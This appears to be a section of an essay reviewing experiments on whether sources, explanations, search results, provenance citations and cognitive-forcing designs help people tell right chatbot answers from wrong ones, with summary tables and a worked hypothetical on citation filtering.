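share of wrong answers accepted = a × (1 − c × f)

Here a is the share of wrong answers that people would accept if they didn't check, c is how often they check, and f is the share of wrong answers that a check exposes. The formula assumes that people who check would otherwise be as trusting as everyone else.

Suppose people accept 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers when it shows no links. Adding links makes people slightly more trusting, so they would accept 65% if they never opened one. Opening a link exposes 70% of wrong answers. If people open links for 10% of answers, they accept 65% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7), or about 60% of wrong answers, roughly the same as without links. If they open links for 64% of answers, they accept about 36%. In this invented example, links reduce accepted errors only if people check more than about 11%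 of answers.

### Sources that contradict the answer

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An imaginary AI called Theta answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two.

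| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

A negative d-prime means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

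Explanations mostly made people more trusting. On average, across answers with and without sources, they raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 79% and of wrong answers from 73% to 80%.

Sources helped people tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. When there was no explanation, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right answers by six, while overall agreement barely changed. The fall for wrong answers is unlikely to be chance, but the rise for right answers could be.

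People opened a source link in only 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had opened a source, 24% if they hadn't opened any, and 20% if there were no sources. Even after opening a source, then, people accepted the wrong answer more often than not. People chose when to click, so the difference between 37% and 24% may be partly because more careful people opened more sources.

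These sources had no part in producing the answers. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and Kim and colleagues took the links from another system, Perplexity. The sources still helped people catch errors because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues expect that junk pages or broken links would not help and might do harm by making answers look more trustworthy.

Showing sources without an explanation was the best design for an AI that is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, adding the explanation would produce more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. But the explanation would also lead them to accept more of the AI's remaining errors, so the better design depends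 on how much harm those errors do.

Search results had a similar effect in *Catch Me if You Search*, an experiment with 560 people by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025). Participants rated the accuracy of nine AI answers, three genuine, three with minor errors and three with major errors. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The genuine answer was that it passes through the body. The answer with a minor error added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the one with a major error claimed that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

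The table gives average accuracy ratings out of 5.

| | Genuine answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three Google results beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| People ran their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Showing people search results helped them tell wrong answers from genuine ones, because it lowered their ratings of only the wrong ones. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and those with minor errors nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62, and reached 0.74 when people searched for themselves. In both versions, about 91% of the results contained a correct answer. These results, too, had played no part in producing the models' answers.

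Answers with minor errors still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. People who ran their own searches had to upload a screenshot of the results, so the experiment can't show how many would have searched without that requirement.

People who saw search results liked the AI less, rating it 3.3 overall compared with 3.55 without them, although the answers were the same. Nahar and colleagues think the rating was lower because people noticed the AI's mistakes, and that the extra reading may have contributed. A company that chose its design by user satisfaction would have left the search results out.

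### Evidence that shows the mistake

Sometimes an explanation shows that the answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil's share of South America's population, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

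Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and 73% when there was no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the extra trust that explanations usually created. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions at random, so other differences between the questions could have contributed. Still, 70% is high for answers that a careful reader could have rejected without opening any sources.

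Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, designed citations that open the calculation behind a figure. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of a shop's users put something in their basket but leave before checking out. It is unclear whether this means 31.3% of all visitors or of those who filled a basket. Hovering over the figure opens a panel listing the steps:

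1. Select visits from mobile devices in South Africa.
2. Find the share that added an item to the basket: 67.3%.
3. Find the share that reached the checkout: 36%.
4. Subtract the second share from the first: 31.3%.

So the figure refers to all South African mobile visitors. This citation records the steps that produced the figure, which the links in the previous two experiments did not.

In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with the program code and its output, and 0.93 with no explanation. This result alone could mean that any technical-looking material raises trust. In a second experiment, with another 90 people, four of the ten claims were wrong.

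| | Rating of correct claims | Rating of wrong claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Citations | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

Citations made people much better at telling correct claims from wrong ones, but the system had done much of the checking for them. It marked each wrong claim in red, along with the conflicting step or figure in the panel, which was already open. The experiment therefore mainly shows that people accept warnings from a fact-checker that is always right. They might do much worse if it missed a mistake or marked a correct claim in red.

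The code is a better test of whether people can find errors themselves, because it had no red marks. One claim was that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, but the figure in the output was 1,844. Another was about visitors aged 45 to 70, but the code never selected that age group. People who saw the code rated the accuracy of such claims far lower than people who saw nothing. All participants did work related to data analysis, and 25 of the 30 in this group had some coding experience, so the result may not extend to ordinary chatbot users. Law and colleagues also measured only how accurate the claims seemed, not what people would have done with them.

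Two-sided arguments can work in a similar way, since a critic of a wrong answer has a real mistake to point out.

### Getting people to look

People seem much more willing to read evidence when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, half of which it got wrong. Participants could click boxes to open two documents. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The documents showed that the original quotation was about badly placed windmills, and that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

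Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, for a d-prime of about 1.0. Links alone gave a d-prime of 0.15 in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The questions were different, and the alternative to using the verdict here was to "do more research", which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

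People who saw no written explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with about 56% for people who saw one. Yet d-prime, a measure of discrimination, was between 0.98 and 1.03 in every group. The explanations referred to specific passages in the documents, and they seem to have saved people some reading without detectably changing discrimination or overall reliance.

In early trials, participants tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to draw their attention back to the AI's verdict. If the evidence is short enough, people may be able to answer the question by reading it, without the AI.

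Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the account of this experiment word for word, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Signs of reliability that people can't inspect have been less useful. In their experiment on gardening, mathematics and medicine, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer each. Some screenshots included source icons, which nobody could open, or a statement of confidence. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and putting it in direct sunlight.

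Warren and colleagues attached signs of high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the signs did not indicate accuracy. High confidence still raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, about as much as the answer being right did. Its effect did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. The signs therefore changed how much people trusted the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, much as a cautious label could lower trust in every answer it appeared on.

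The eight people interviewed for the same project wanted to see evidence for themselves. They tended to prefer excerpts from sources, which take less effort to check than links. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called this cognitive forcing and tested three versions of it. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

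This is good evidence that people over-rely on advice less, but weaker evidence that they get better at telling right advice from wrong. People who have committed to an answer may resist all advice, which could explain why people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled rejected so much correct advice. Delaying the AI's answer can expose a disagreement, but it gives people nothing new to check, so they still need some way to find out who is right.

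Cognitive forcing takes effort, and people didn't like it. *To Trust or to Think* reports a trade-off between how well people performed and how much they trusted and preferred the system. People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call high need for cognition, benefited more than others. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine or law to accept the extra effort more readily than consumers, who typically abandon demanding systems.

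Showing the relevant passage in place looks the most promising of these designs for factual questions. It makes the answer easy to check and lets readers see evidence that might contradict it. A bare link can lead to the same evidence, but most people don't open it. A delay might work best combined with a passage, so that people form a view and then test it against the passage. These comparisons come from different experiments, though. A direct test would give people the same sources as links, as passages and after a delay, and measure how many right and wrong answers they accepted.

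### Removing citations that fail a check

Software can also do some of the checking before the reader sees the answer, by comparing each claim with its source and removing citations that don't support the claim. The hypothetical chatbot from earlier gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its sources support 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The table shows what a perfect support check would do.

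| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation kept | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Citation removed | 8 | 14 | 36% |

The presence of a citation would now be informative, even to someone who never opens it. But opening it would no longer catch any errors, because the sources for all six remaining wrong answers repeat the mistake. A careful reader would have to look for an independent source instead.

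Actual checkers are less reliable. The software in Agnoli and colleagues' health audit often missed support that people found. A filter built on it would remove many good citations, and readers might then reject correct answers.

There is little evidence on how people respond to such a filter. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing false information from answers can increase trust. That intervention is different because it changes the answers themselves, and higher trust doesn't show that people got better at spotting the remaining errors.

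A support check also lets post-rationalized citations through, because it doesn't test whether the model used the source. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but many people also take a citation as an account of how the AI got its answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them. Nine thought its responses explained, somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers. One of them said that a citation "kind of implies" that the information came from that source. Removing every unsupported citation would leave that impression intact and could make it more convincing.
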